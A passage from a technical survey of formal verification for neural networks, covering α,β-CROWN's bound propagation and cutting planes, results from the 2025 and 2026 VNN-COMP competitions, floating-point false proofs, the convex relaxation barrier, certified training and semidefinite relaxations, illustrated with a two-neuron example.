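z = t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z)

to replace an active neuron with two neurons, both of which are unstable if t lies strictly inside the range of z. The 2026 version mixes original and altered networks and contains 96 true properties. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple, which never splits, proved 28 of them, while two tools that do split proved all 96.

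### Bound propagation in place of the solver

One of those two tools, α,β-CROWN, comes from a group led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and won the competition in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It uses branch and bound, but for each case it usually uses bound propagation instead of solving a linear program. A linear program has variables for every neuron, and the standard algorithms for solving it take many steps that depend on earlier ones, so they run inefficiently on a GPU. Bound propagation needs little more than matrix multiplication, so a GPU can process a large batch of cases at once.

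For the two-neuron network, bound propagation replaces h1 with 1 + z1/2 and h2 with 1 + z2/2, then substitutes the formulas for z1 and z2 to get y ≤ 2 + x1. Since x1 can't exceed 1 on the square, the upper bound is 3, the same as the linear program's. In deeper networks, the bound from propagation is often somewhat looser than the linear program's, and α,β-CROWN adjusts two sets of numbers, α and β, to compensate.

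Each α is the slope of a linear lower bound on a ReLU. The verifier can choose any α between 0 and 1, because the line α·z then stays at or below max(0, z). Suppose the property to prove is y ≥ −0.5. With α = 1 for both neurons, the bound is y ≥ z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which can be as low as −2 and so doesn't prove the property. With α = 0 for both, the bound is y ≥ 0, which does. In a large network, the best α differs from neuron to neuron, and α,β-CROWN searches for good values by gradient ascent.

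The numbers called β bring in the splits. In the case where both neurons are active, y = 2·x1, and the minimum of 2·x1 over the square is −2. But this case contains only points with z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, where x1 can't be negative. A linear program would include these two conditions as constraints. β-CROWN instead subtracts multiples of z1 and z2, which can only lower the value when both are non-negative:

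y ≥ 2·x1 − β1·z1 − β2·z2

With β1 = β2 = 1, the right-hand side is 2·x1 − (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 0, which is the correct minimum. Every allowed choice of α and β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting them at any time without risking a false proof.

For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN still uses a MILP solver, with the formulation of Tjeng and colleagues and bounds computed by its own propagation. It can also split a curved function's input range in two, since a pair of straight lines fits a short piece of a curve better than a long one. If a property holds with some margin, it may be provable even when the pieces are not exactly linear.

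### Cutting planes and clipping

Another way to shrink the tree is to tighten the relaxation with cutting planes. A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that holds for every point the search still has to consider but excludes some fractional solutions. In 2024, α,β-CROWN added a technique called BICCOS, which derives cuts from cases the search has already closed and doesn't need an external MILP solver (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*).

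In the two-neuron network, for example, closing the case z1 ≤ 0 shows that any counterexample to y ≤ 2.2 must have a1 = 1. The search later closes the case z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0. The proof for this case does not need the condition on z1, because y = h1 ≤ 2 whenever neuron 2 is inactive. So any counterexample must also have a2 = 1. Adding a1 = 1 and a2 = 1 to the original relaxation gives y = 2·x1 ≤ 2, which completes the proof.

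The cuts are more useful in larger trees. If the search has closed the case a1 = 1, a2 = 0, a3 = 1, the corresponding cut is

a1 − a2 + a3 ≤ 1

This rules out the same combination as one of NeuralSAT's learned clauses would. Because it is a linear inequality, it also rules out fractional points such as (0.75, 0.25, 0.75), where the left-hand side is 1.25. It can therefore lower the bounds of cases the search has not reached yet.

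In 2025, the developers added a step called Clip-and-Verify. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it removes parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample and then tightens the bounds on the neurons. A hand calculation for y ≤ 2.2 illustrates the principle. The first relaxation gave y ≤ 2 + x1, so a counterexample would need x1 > 0.2, and the verifier can discard the rest of the square. On what remains, z1 and z2 run from −0.8 to 2 instead of −2 to 2. Repeating the calculation with these bounds lowers the result, which permits more clipping:

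| Round | Inputs kept | Range of z1 and z2 | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | −2 to 2 | 3 |
| 1 | x1 ≥ 0.2 | −0.8 to 2 | 2.57 |
| 2 | x1 ≥ 0.74 | −0.26 to 2 | 2.23 |
| 3 | x1 ≥ 0.983 | −0.017 to 2 | 2.02 |

The third round proves the property without any splits. Clipping is less effective with thousands of inputs, because each one affects the output so little that a single inequality rarely excludes any of its range. The developers report that the new step more than halved both the problem size and the running time in their own example, which has few inputs. They were verifying Lyapunov functions, which are functions of a system's state that certify its stability.

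### Results of the 2025 and 2026 competitions

The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participating teams had voted to include, and 9 extended ones. The best tool on each benchmark got 100 points, so a perfect score in the regular track was 1,600. α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, or 95%. This percentage makes the field look somewhat stronger than it is, because 1,080 of the instances come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each.

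In July 2026, thirteen tools competed on 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances. Vibecheck, a newcomer that combines most of the techniques described so far, came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The reports on both years conclude that the strongest tools pair GPU-based bound propagation with branch and bound.

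The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks. An instance counts as solved if the tool proved the property or found a valid counterexample. The time limits are averages for 2026.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | about 27 s | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
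| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | about 10 min | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

The instances can change from year to year, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean a better tool. The figures also depend on how the designers chose the instances. For the transformers and both ResNet benchmarks (CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet), they left out images that plain bound propagation can already verify. The α,β-CROWN team designed these three benchmarks and several others, which might have favoured its tool, although Vibecheck did almost as well on most of them.

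### Why the number of parameters misleads

VGG-16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every VGG-16 instance and left more than a third of the transformer instances open. The VGG-16 properties allow changes to a photograph that range from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 17 of the 18 properties and refuted the other. In 2026, it proved all 18, and Vibecheck proved 16. Neither competition report gives the maximum change allowed to each value, so these results don't show how large a disturbance the network can withstand.

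Parameters are fixed numbers during verification, and having more of them mainly makes each multiplication slower. About three quarters of VGG-16's parameters are in a single layer with only 4,096 neurons. The network has about 13.6 million ReLUs, and an exact search would be infeasible if most of them were unstable. But a change to one pixel affects only 576 of the 3.2 million neurons in the first layer, because each neuron takes its input from a patch of 3 × 3 pixels. More neurons are affected in later layers, but if the change is small, most of them stay on one side of zero.

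The two transformers have two and three layers and classify small CIFAR-10 images with about 60% accuracy. Each property allows every pixel value to change by up to 1/255. The attention mechanism makes these properties hard to verify because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and passes the results through a softmax, a function built from exponentials. Linear bounds on a product of two varying quantities are loose, and splitting tightens them only gradually. The comparison with VGG-16 isn't entirely fair, because the transformer instances exclude both the easy proofs and the images for which a PGD attack finds a counterexample, and they have a time limit of 100 seconds instead of 20 minutes.

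One 2026 entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This result needs caution because the benchmark's designers removed nearly all instances with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reported every instance as proved would also score 200. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also returned ten wrong answers or invalid counterexamples on other benchmarks.

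In contrast to VGG-16, the drone benchmark has a network of just 275 parameters, but its properties cover large regions of the state space, where many neurons can switch. In 2025, only α,β-CROWN solved any of the 80 instances. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 80, while PyRAT found 8 of the 12 counterexamples but proved none of the 68 true properties.

Training still matters as much as it did for Tjeng and colleagues. One new benchmark in 2026 used six image classifiers that had been through training designed to make proofs easier. Its designer, Konstantin Kaulen, first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out, but they were spread unevenly. These are the figures for the four CIFAR-10 networks:

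| Allowed change per pixel value | Network | Accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

The networks trained for the larger change were easier to settle, even though their input sets were four times as wide in every direction, probably because their training pushed harder towards stable neurons, which greatly reduced their accuracy. The timeouts also make it unclear which of the first two networks is more robust. Depending on how the timed-out cases would turn out, the standard network is truly robust on between 66.0% and 72.6% of images, and the wide network on between 60.3% and 74.6%.

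### Rounding errors and false proofs

The result of a rounded calculation can depend on the order of its steps. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting first and then adding the 1 gives 1. A GPU and a CPU often add a layer's terms in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on the two.

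Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants in the 2025 competition that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore published two sets of results, one that required an exact violation on the evaluation machine and one that allowed a tolerance of 0.000001. Only the fifth and sixth places changed, but some individual results changed drastically.

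On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, under the exact rule, the verifier NNV got credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples. There were only 200 instances, so at least 19 properties counted as both proved and refuted. With the tolerance, the organisers marked 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong, and its score on the benchmark fell from 100 to 0. These false proofs may have come from NNV's probabilistic method. Rounding in the network probably didn't cause them, since several tools found counterexamples to some of the same properties within seconds.

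SoundnessBench tests for false proofs. In 2025, all 50 of its properties were false, and their counterexamples were hard to find with standard attacks. α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the benchmark, found counterexamples to all 50. NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA reported 18. The exact rule penalised none of these 30 answers, and the tolerant rule penalised all of them. The 2026 version also included some true properties, and α,β-CROWN received a penalty that year.

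For 2026, the organisers tightened the rules on counterexamples and fixed the software version they use to run the network. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the version makes the verdicts reproducible but does not settle whether a borderline counterexample is real. The reference run also rounds, so its output can differ from the exact value that most verifiers analyse.

MILP solvers can also introduce errors because they accept a binary variable that is only close to a whole number, by default within 0.00001 in Gurobi. If a careless encoding uses u = 1,000,000, then a = 0.00001 counts as 0, but the constraint h ≤ u·a still allows an "inactive" neuron to output 10. This can produce a spurious counterexample, which running the network exposes. A false report of infeasibility is worse because it gives no counterexample to check. Brix and colleagues report such a case from 2024,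 when α,β-CROWN's developers found that Marabou gave unsound results on the vision transformers. Marabou had passed its encoding to Gurobi, which could report "infeasible" for problems that should have had counterexamples.

A verifier can guard against floating-point error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the exact one. PyRAT's developers promise this kind of soundness when the tool runs on a CPU, but not in its GPU mode. The other remedy is a certificate, such as Marabou can produce. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require one for every property a tool declares true, as they already require a counterexample for every property it declares false.

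## Linear relaxations and the convex barrier

Branch and bound usually bounds each case with a linear relaxation, which replaces each ReLU with linear inequalities. A verifier can also apply the relaxation once, without splitting into cases, and the result then depends entirely on how tight the relaxation is.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the method that needs the least computation, keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. If each input to a layer lies within a radius r of a centre c, the values of Wx + b lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each interval gives the input intervals for the next layer.

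In the two-neuron network, the centre is (0, 0) and both radii are 1, which again gives a range of 0 to 4 for y. Finding this range takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but the upper bound is double the true maximum. The hidden units cannot both reach their upper bound of 2 at once, because h1 = 2 requires the input (1, 1) and h2 = 2 requires (1, −1). The intervals do not capture how the neurons depend on shared inputs.

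### The triangle relaxation

The triangle relaxation keeps a link between each neuron's input and its output. For an unstable neuron whose input z runs from l to u, it replaces h = max(0, z) with three inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These inequalities describe a triangle in the plane of z and h, the smallest convex set containing the graph of the ReLU between l and u. With l = −2 and u = 2, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 1 + z/2, which leads to the bound y ≤ 3 from the previous section.

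The top edge of the triangle is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where it allows h = 1 instead of 0. As the previous section showed, at x = (1, 0) it allows each hidden unit to reach 1.5 instead of 1, so the total excess is 1.

No convex relaxation of either ReLU alone could be tighter, given only its input range. The looseness comes from relaxing the neurons separately. If we treat y as a single function on the square, the lowest linear upper bound is 1 + x1, which gives the correct maximum of 2. But finding the tightest convex relaxation of a whole network is as hard as verifying the network exactly.

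### CROWN and DeepPoly

CROWN and DeepPoly are two bound-propagation methods, and Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, describe them as mathematically identical. They keep the top edge of each triangle but only one lower line, α·z, with a slope α between 0 and 1. An upper bound on the output then takes three steps:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. Replace each neuron by its upper line if its weight is positive and by its lower line if its weight is negative.
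2. Substitute the formulas for z, which gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons, and repeat until only the network's inputs are left.
3. Maximise the resulting linear function over the input set. For a box, this means setting each input to one end of its range.

Lower bounds work the same way with the lines swapped. The lines depend on l and u for each neuron, so the method first has to bound every earlier layer. The amount of computation therefore grows with the square of the number of layers, as Salman and colleagues point out. Bound propagation works best when the input set is a box, and its bounds are much looser when the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change to the input, as the next section explains.

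Keeping only one lower line can lose precision. For example, the property y ≥ x1 holds everywhere on the square. The usual rule sets α to 0 when −l ≥ u and to 1 otherwise, so here it sets both slopes to 0. This gives y − x1 ≥ −x1, which can be as low as −1 and is too weak to prove the property. Setting both slopes to 1 gives y − x1 ≥ x1, which can also be −1. With both slopes at 1/2, the lower lines add up to (z1 + z2)/2 = x1, so y − x1 ≥ 0, which proves the property. The triangle relaxation reaches the same bound without searching for slopes, because it keeps both lower edges.

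### One limit for primal and dual methods

By 2019 researchers had published many fast verifiers, and Salman and colleagues showed that most of them fit one framework. Each verifier replaces every activation function with convex constraints between its input and output, then solves the resulting problem exactly or approximately. For ReLU networks, the triangle is the tightest relaxation in this framework, so none of these methods can produce a better bound than the triangle linear program with the tightest neuron bounds it can compute.

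Dual methods seemed to offer a way around this, because some of them leave the ReLU as it is. They relax the equations that connect the layers and charge a price for breaking them. In the two-neuron network, let each ReLU act on its own copy c of z, where c can be any number from −2 to 2, and add p·(z − c) to the objective for each neuron. This gives an upper bound on y for any price p, since the solver could always choose c = z, which makes the extra terms zero. The objective becomes

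p·(z1 + z2) + [ReLU(c1) − p·c1] + [ReLU(c2) − p·c2]

With p = 0, the maximum is 0 + 2 + 2 = 4, which is the interval bound. With p = 1/2, the first term is x1, which is at most 1, and each bracket is also at most 1, so the maximum is 3. No other value of p gives a lower maximum, even if p differs between the two neurons, so the best bound with the exact ReLU is 3, the same as with the triangle relaxation.

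Salman and colleagues proved that the triangle linear program, its dual and the dual of the original problem all have the same optimal value under two conditions. They call this shared limit the convex relaxation barrier. The functions that bound each activation must have limited slope, and no two outputs of an activation layer may depend on the same input to that layer. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh layers meet both conditions, as does max-pooling over windows that do not overlap.

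They then measured how much the barrier matters in practice. They solved the triangle linear program for the bounds of every neuron and then for the output, which took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. The table gives some results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons that classify MNIST images of handwritten digits. The PGD column gives the percentage of test images that were already misclassified or for which a gradient search found a misclassified input within the allowed change. The other columns give the percentage that each method failed to prove robust.

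| Training | Change per pixel (scale 0 to 1) | PGD attack | MILP, one-hour limit | Best triangle bound | Bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4 | 48.7 | 65.7 | 75.9 |
| On inputs found by PGD | 0.1 | 15.9 | 34.4 | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| On bounds from a relaxation | 0.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 18.3 |

On the network trained against PGD, the MILP solver proved 65.6% of images robust and the best triangle bound proved 38.4%. So at least 27% of the images were robust, but no method in the framework could prove it. Solving the relaxation exactly instead of approximately raised the share proved robust by only about ten percentage points.

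A second experiment estimated the minimum adversarial distortion, the smallest change that alters the network's answer. PGD gives an upper bound, since any successful attack shows that the minimum is no larger than the change it used, and a relaxation gives a lower bound. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the PGD bound was 1.5 to 5 times the best lower bound from layer-wise relaxation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was 1.5 to 2 times the lower bound. These ratios come from only ten images per dataset. Part of the gap may be due to PGD missing smaller harmful changes, but the MILP results show that the relaxation causes much of it.

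### Relaxing a neuron together with its weights

One way past the barrier is to relax each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, found all the inequalities that describe the tightest convex relaxation of this combination when the neuron's inputs range over a box. For the two-neuron network, they give these upper bounds:

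- h1 ≤ 1 + x1 and h1 ≤ 1 + x2
- h2 ≤ 1 + x1 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2

The new bounds are valid. For example, h1 ≤ 1 + x2 holds because h1 is either 0 or x1 + x2, and neither can exceed 1 + x2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Adding h1 ≤ 1 + x2 to h2 ≤ 1 − x2 gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum, so both properties from the first section follow without a split. The top edge of the triangle for neuron 1, h1 ≤ 1 + (x1 + x2)/2, is the average of the two new bounds on h1, so it is weaker. At (1, 0), the new bounds limit each hidden unit to at most 1, its true value.

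A neuron with two inputs has two such upper-bound inequalities, but one with 100 inputs can have about 5 × 10^30. A solver can avoid listing them all by finding the one that a candidate solution violates most, which takes time proportional to the number of inputs, and adding only that one. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues added the inequalities to both bound propagation and the triangle linear program. They tested both strengthened methods on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, leaving out those the network misclassified. The table shows the number of images proved and, where comparable, the average time per image.

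| Method | 6 layers of 100 | 9 layers of 200 | Large convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 652 (7.4 s) |
| DeepPoly with new inequalities | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57 s) | 691 (16 s) |
| Triangle linear program | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 743 (25 s) |
| Linear program with new inequalities | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 771 (102 s) |
| kPoly (several neurons at once) | 441 | 506 | 736 |
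| No counterexample found by attack | 842 | 911 | 831 |

On the two fully connected networks, the improved version of DeepPoly proved more images robust than the full triangle program did, in a fraction of the time. But the best method still proved only 52% to 58% of the images on which the attack failed. The figure was 93% for the convolutional network, whose training was designed to make proofs easier.

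The new inequalities assume that a neuron's inputs can vary independently within a box. This holds in the first layer of the two-neuron network, but the inputs to deeper layers are outputs of neurons that depend on one another, so the bounds are no longer exact. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) found that the inequalities can give looser bounds than the triangle if the solver leaves out the separate bounds l and u on each neuron. They wrote GPU solvers that include both the inequalities and these separate bounds, and got better bounds than a commercial solver in about a tenth of the time.

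### Several neurons at once

Multi-neuron relaxations, such as the one in kPoly, constrain several neurons of the same layer jointly. In the two-neuron network, z1 and z2 share their inputs, so |z1| + |z2| is at most 2. The pair (z1, z2) therefore lies in a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). At these corners h1 + h2 is 2, 2, 0 and 0, and because h1 + h2 is convex, its maximum over the diamond occurs at a corner. A joint relaxation of both neurons thus gives y ≤ 2.

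Researchers have recently studied what such relaxations can achieve in principle. Two networks can compute the same function but give different bounds, so one question is whether every function has at least one network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. Baader and colleagues answered this for piecewise linear functions, requiring the bounds to be exact on every box of inputs:

- With one input, interval bounds are exact for some network computing any function that never decreases. Earlier work had shown that no network for |x| has this property.
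- The triangle and DeepPoly also handle every convex function of one input, including |x|.
- Multi-neuron relaxations handle every piecewise linear function of one input, with a single hidden layer.
- With two inputs, no finite ReLU network that computes max(x1, x2) has exact triangle bounds on every box.

The last result is surprising because the maximum of this function on a box is trivial to find, at the corner where both inputs are largest. The proof looks at a small region around a point with x1 = x2, chosen so that every neuron either switches exactly on that line or does not switch in the region. The triangle relaxation of the network there is no tighter than that of x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). After rescaling to inputs between 0 and 1, the relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 for this expression, whose true maximum is 1.

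The theorem rules out exact bounds, but close bounds are still possible. As Baader and colleagues note, earlier work proved that any continuous function on a closed, bounded region can be approximated by a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within any chosen error ε. Such networks may be very large, and there is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to find them.

A tighter relaxation handles this example. Since x1 ≤ 1, the neuron's output is at most 1 − x2, which lowers the bound to 1. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) uses this argument to show that a simple relaxation of this kind is exact for the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1. But the paper also proves that no multi-neuron relaxation is exact for all networks. The theorem covers even the strongest layer-wise relaxation, which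 takes the smallest convex set containing each layer's joint inputs and outputs. For any polytope of inputs with more than one point and any number T, there is a ReLU network whose true minimum this relaxation misses by at least T, and another whose true maximum it misses by at least T.

Their example uses the same square of inputs as the two-neuron network. The first layer computes

- u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)
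- u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

and later layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The pair (u1, u2) can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2), but when both values are positive their sum is at most 1. The output is therefore never below 1. The point (1, 1) is halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so every convex set that contains both of them also contains (1, 1), where the output would be 0. A layer-wise relaxation cannot remove this point later, because its constraints on later layers never shrink the set allowed for earlier ones. Multiplying the final weights by 1,000 turns the error of 1 into an error of 1,000.

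A relaxation that handles several layers jointly has the same problem unless it handles all of them. Suppose it can handle any fixed fraction of the network's layers jointly, say 90%. Between the two parts of the example, Mao and colleagues add layers that leave their inputs unchanged, until no group of jointly handled layers connects the parts. The error can then again be arbitrarily large. They extend the result to sigmoid and tanh networks and have checked all their proofs in Lean, a program for formal mathematics.

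This theorem holds however long the relaxation takes to compute and does not assume P ≠ NP, unlike the hardness proof from the SMT section, which limits only polynomial-time methods. It does not apply to methods that split the problem into cases, and it does not establish how often the bad networks occur in practice. Mao and colleagues also prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent one that the strongest layer-wise relaxation bounds exactly. But their construction adds layers that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum, so those values must be known in advance.

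### Training networks to suit the verifier

Engineers can choose the network as well as the verifier. Training for robustness would ideally minimise the worst loss (the measure of error that training reduces) over all allowed changes to each training image, but computing this worst case is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at an input found by a PGD attack. This loss is a lower bound on the worst case. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound computed from a relaxation.

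Training with interval bounds consistently gives better results than training with linear relaxations, even though the linear relaxations are tighter. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two explanations from earlier work: tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise, and interval training produces networks whose interval bounds are unusually tight.

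The interval upper bound for the two-neuron network is loose because raising x2 increases z1 and decreases z2, so the calculation uses x2 = 1 for z1 and x2 = −1 for z2. The bound would be exact if the same input maximised both neurons. Interval training penalises such conflicts between neurons, but this also restricts what the network can compute, which probably explains part of the loss in accuracy.

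Recent methods reduce this cost by combining the two kinds of loss:

(1 − w)·(loss under attack) + w·(interval loss)

The combination is no longer an upper bound on the worst case, but the final proofs are still sound because a branch-and-bound verifier checks the finished network separately. The best weight w can be very small. Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. As w fell, ordinary accuracy rose. Verified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply.

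Their method, AD-CERT, also uses a second network, already adversarially trained, as a teacher. The new network learns to match its output probabilities on attacked images to the teacher's on the originals. The table compares AD-CERT with pure interval training and with the teachers, all using a seven-layer convolutional network. The teachers' second figure is the share of images they still classified correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

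| Dataset and change per pixel value | AD-CERT: accuracy / verified | Interval training: accuracy / verified | Teacher: accuracy / survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.9% / 94.0% | 98.5% / 93.8% | 99.4% / 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.2% / 65.1% | 67.5% / 56.0% | 88.7% / 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.7% / 35.8% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 73.6% / 42.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.1% / 28.2% | 26.8% / 19.8% | 46.8% / 33.2% |

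The verifier is no longer the main reason these networks lose certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with changes of 8/255, the AD-CERT network classified 36.7% of images correctly under AutoAttack and the verifier proved 35.8% robust, so a perfect verifier could add at most about one percentage point. Certified training has largely removed the conservatism of the bounds, but it did so by producing a less accurate network, whose ordinary accuracy is 20 points below the teacher's.

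De Palma's *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) introduces CC-Dist, which trains a network to match its teacher's internal features. The two networks have the same architecture and differ only in how they were trained. On CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255, they seem about equally robust, since AutoAttack failed on 73.3% of images for the teacher and 70.7% for the new network. But with ten minutes per image, the verifier proved robustness on only 1.2% of the first 500 test images for the teacher, against 64.4% for the new network. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with changes of 1/255, CC-Dist reached 28.6% ordinary accuracy and 14.1% verified accuracy.

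Small differences between the leading methods mean little. On CIFAR-10 with changes of 8/255, the ReLU methods that Melis and colleagues compare range from 35.3% to 35.8% verified accuracy, while De Palma's six repetitions of CC-Dist have an uncertainty of half a percentage point either way. Verified accuracy in this setting has hardly improved on interval training, and most of the progress has been in ordinary accuracy. With changes of 2/255, one of the networks from the 2026 competition beats AD-CERT on both measures, with 83.5% ordinary accuracy and 66.0% verified accuracy.

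SortNet, a network without ReLUs, has the best result for changes of 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' comparison, with 54.8% accuracy and 40.4% verified accuracy. None of its outputs can change by more than the largest change to any input, so a single run of the network gives a guarantee. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations for changes this large. For the smaller changes, SortNet does worse than AD-CERT, with only 18.2% verified accuracy on TinyImageNet.

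It is still unclear whether training with tighter relaxations would produce better networks if the optimisation problems could be solved. Baader and colleagues' theorem suggests that single-neuron relaxations restrict what a network can learn while remaining exactly verifiable. Mao and colleagues propose training with multi-neuron relaxations instead, but leave a practical algorithm to future work. Such training would require considerable computation because it has to recompute the bounds at every step.

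## Semidefinite relaxations: tighter bounds at cubic cost

The convex barrier limits methods that relax each activation function separately. A semidefinite relaxation avoids it by also constraining products of neurons, such as h1·h2, which relates neurons that share inputs. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced the version that most later work builds on. On the two-neuron network, this relaxation lowers the upper bound on y from 3 to about 2.41, which is enough to prove y ≤ 2.5 but not y ≤ 2.2.

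### From a ReLU to a matrix

The equation h = max(0, z) is equivalent to three conditions:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h(h − z) = 0

The last condition forces h to equal either 0 or z, and the other two make it the larger of them. Two of the conditions are linear, so the only difficulty is the product. The relaxation deals with it as follows:

1. Collect the number 1, the inputs and the hidden neurons in a vector v. For the two-neuron network, v = (1, x1, x2, h1, h2).
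2. Form the matrix P = v·vᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of entries of v. Here it has five rows and five columns, and its first row is v itself.
3. Rewrite every condition as a linear condition on the entries of P. For example, h1(h1 − z1) = 0 says that the entry for h1² equals the sum of the entries for x1·h1 and x2·h1. The range −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 says that the entry for x1² is at most 1.
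4. Let P be any matrix that meets these conditions and is positive semidefinite, which means that wᵀPw is never negative for any vector w.

Every matrix of the form v·vᵀ is positive semidefinite and has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Step 4 still requires P to be positive semidefinite but drops the rank-one requirement. No other step loses information, so the bound is exact if the best P has rank one. The resulting problem is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can solve in polynomial time.

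### The bound on the two-neuron network

A matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its entries are the dot products of some set of vectors. The relaxation therefore replaces each number with a vector, written here with a capital letter. The number 1 becomes a vector E of length 1, and x1 becomes X1. The value that the relaxation assigns to x1 is E·X1, the part of X1 that points along E. The conditions become geometric:

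- X1 and X2 have length at most 1.
- H1 is perpendicular to H1 − Z1, where Z1 = X1 + X2.
- H2 is perpendicular to H2 − Z2, where Z2 = X1 − X2.

By a theorem from school geometry, the points H for which H is perpendicular to H − Z form a sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to Z. Its centre is Z/2 and its radius is |Z|/2, so the furthest H can reach along E is

E·H ≤ (E·Z + |Z|)/2

Adding the two neurons gives y ≤ E·X1 + (|Z1| + |Z2|)/2. The first term is at most 1. The second is at most √2, because |Z1|² + |Z2|² = 2|X1|² + 2|X2|² ≤ 4 and therefore |Z1| + |Z2| ≤ 2√2. The bound is therefore 1 + √2, or about 2.414.

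The relaxation reaches this value when X1 = E and X2 is a unit vector perpendicular to E. It then assigns 0 to x2 and 1 to x2². No single number x2 gives both values, but 0 and 1 are the averages of x2 and x2² over the two points x2 = 1 and x2 = −1. Dropping the rank condition allows such averages.

For either neuron alone, |Z| can be as large as 2, and h is then at most 1 + z/2, the top edge of the triangle. The semidefinite bound is tighter because |Z1| and |Z2| cannot both be 2. At (1, 0), each hidden unit can therefore reach only 1.207, compared with 1.5 under the triangle relaxation.

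The semidefinite bound's advantage over the triangle bound can grow with the size of the layer. Raghunathan and colleagues considered a layer with m neurons and d inputs between −1 and 1, with every weight chosen at random as −1 or 1. The triangle bound on the sum of the neurons is at least md/2. With high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m and d are equal, the ratio of the triangle bound to the semidefinite bound grows at least in proportion to √d.

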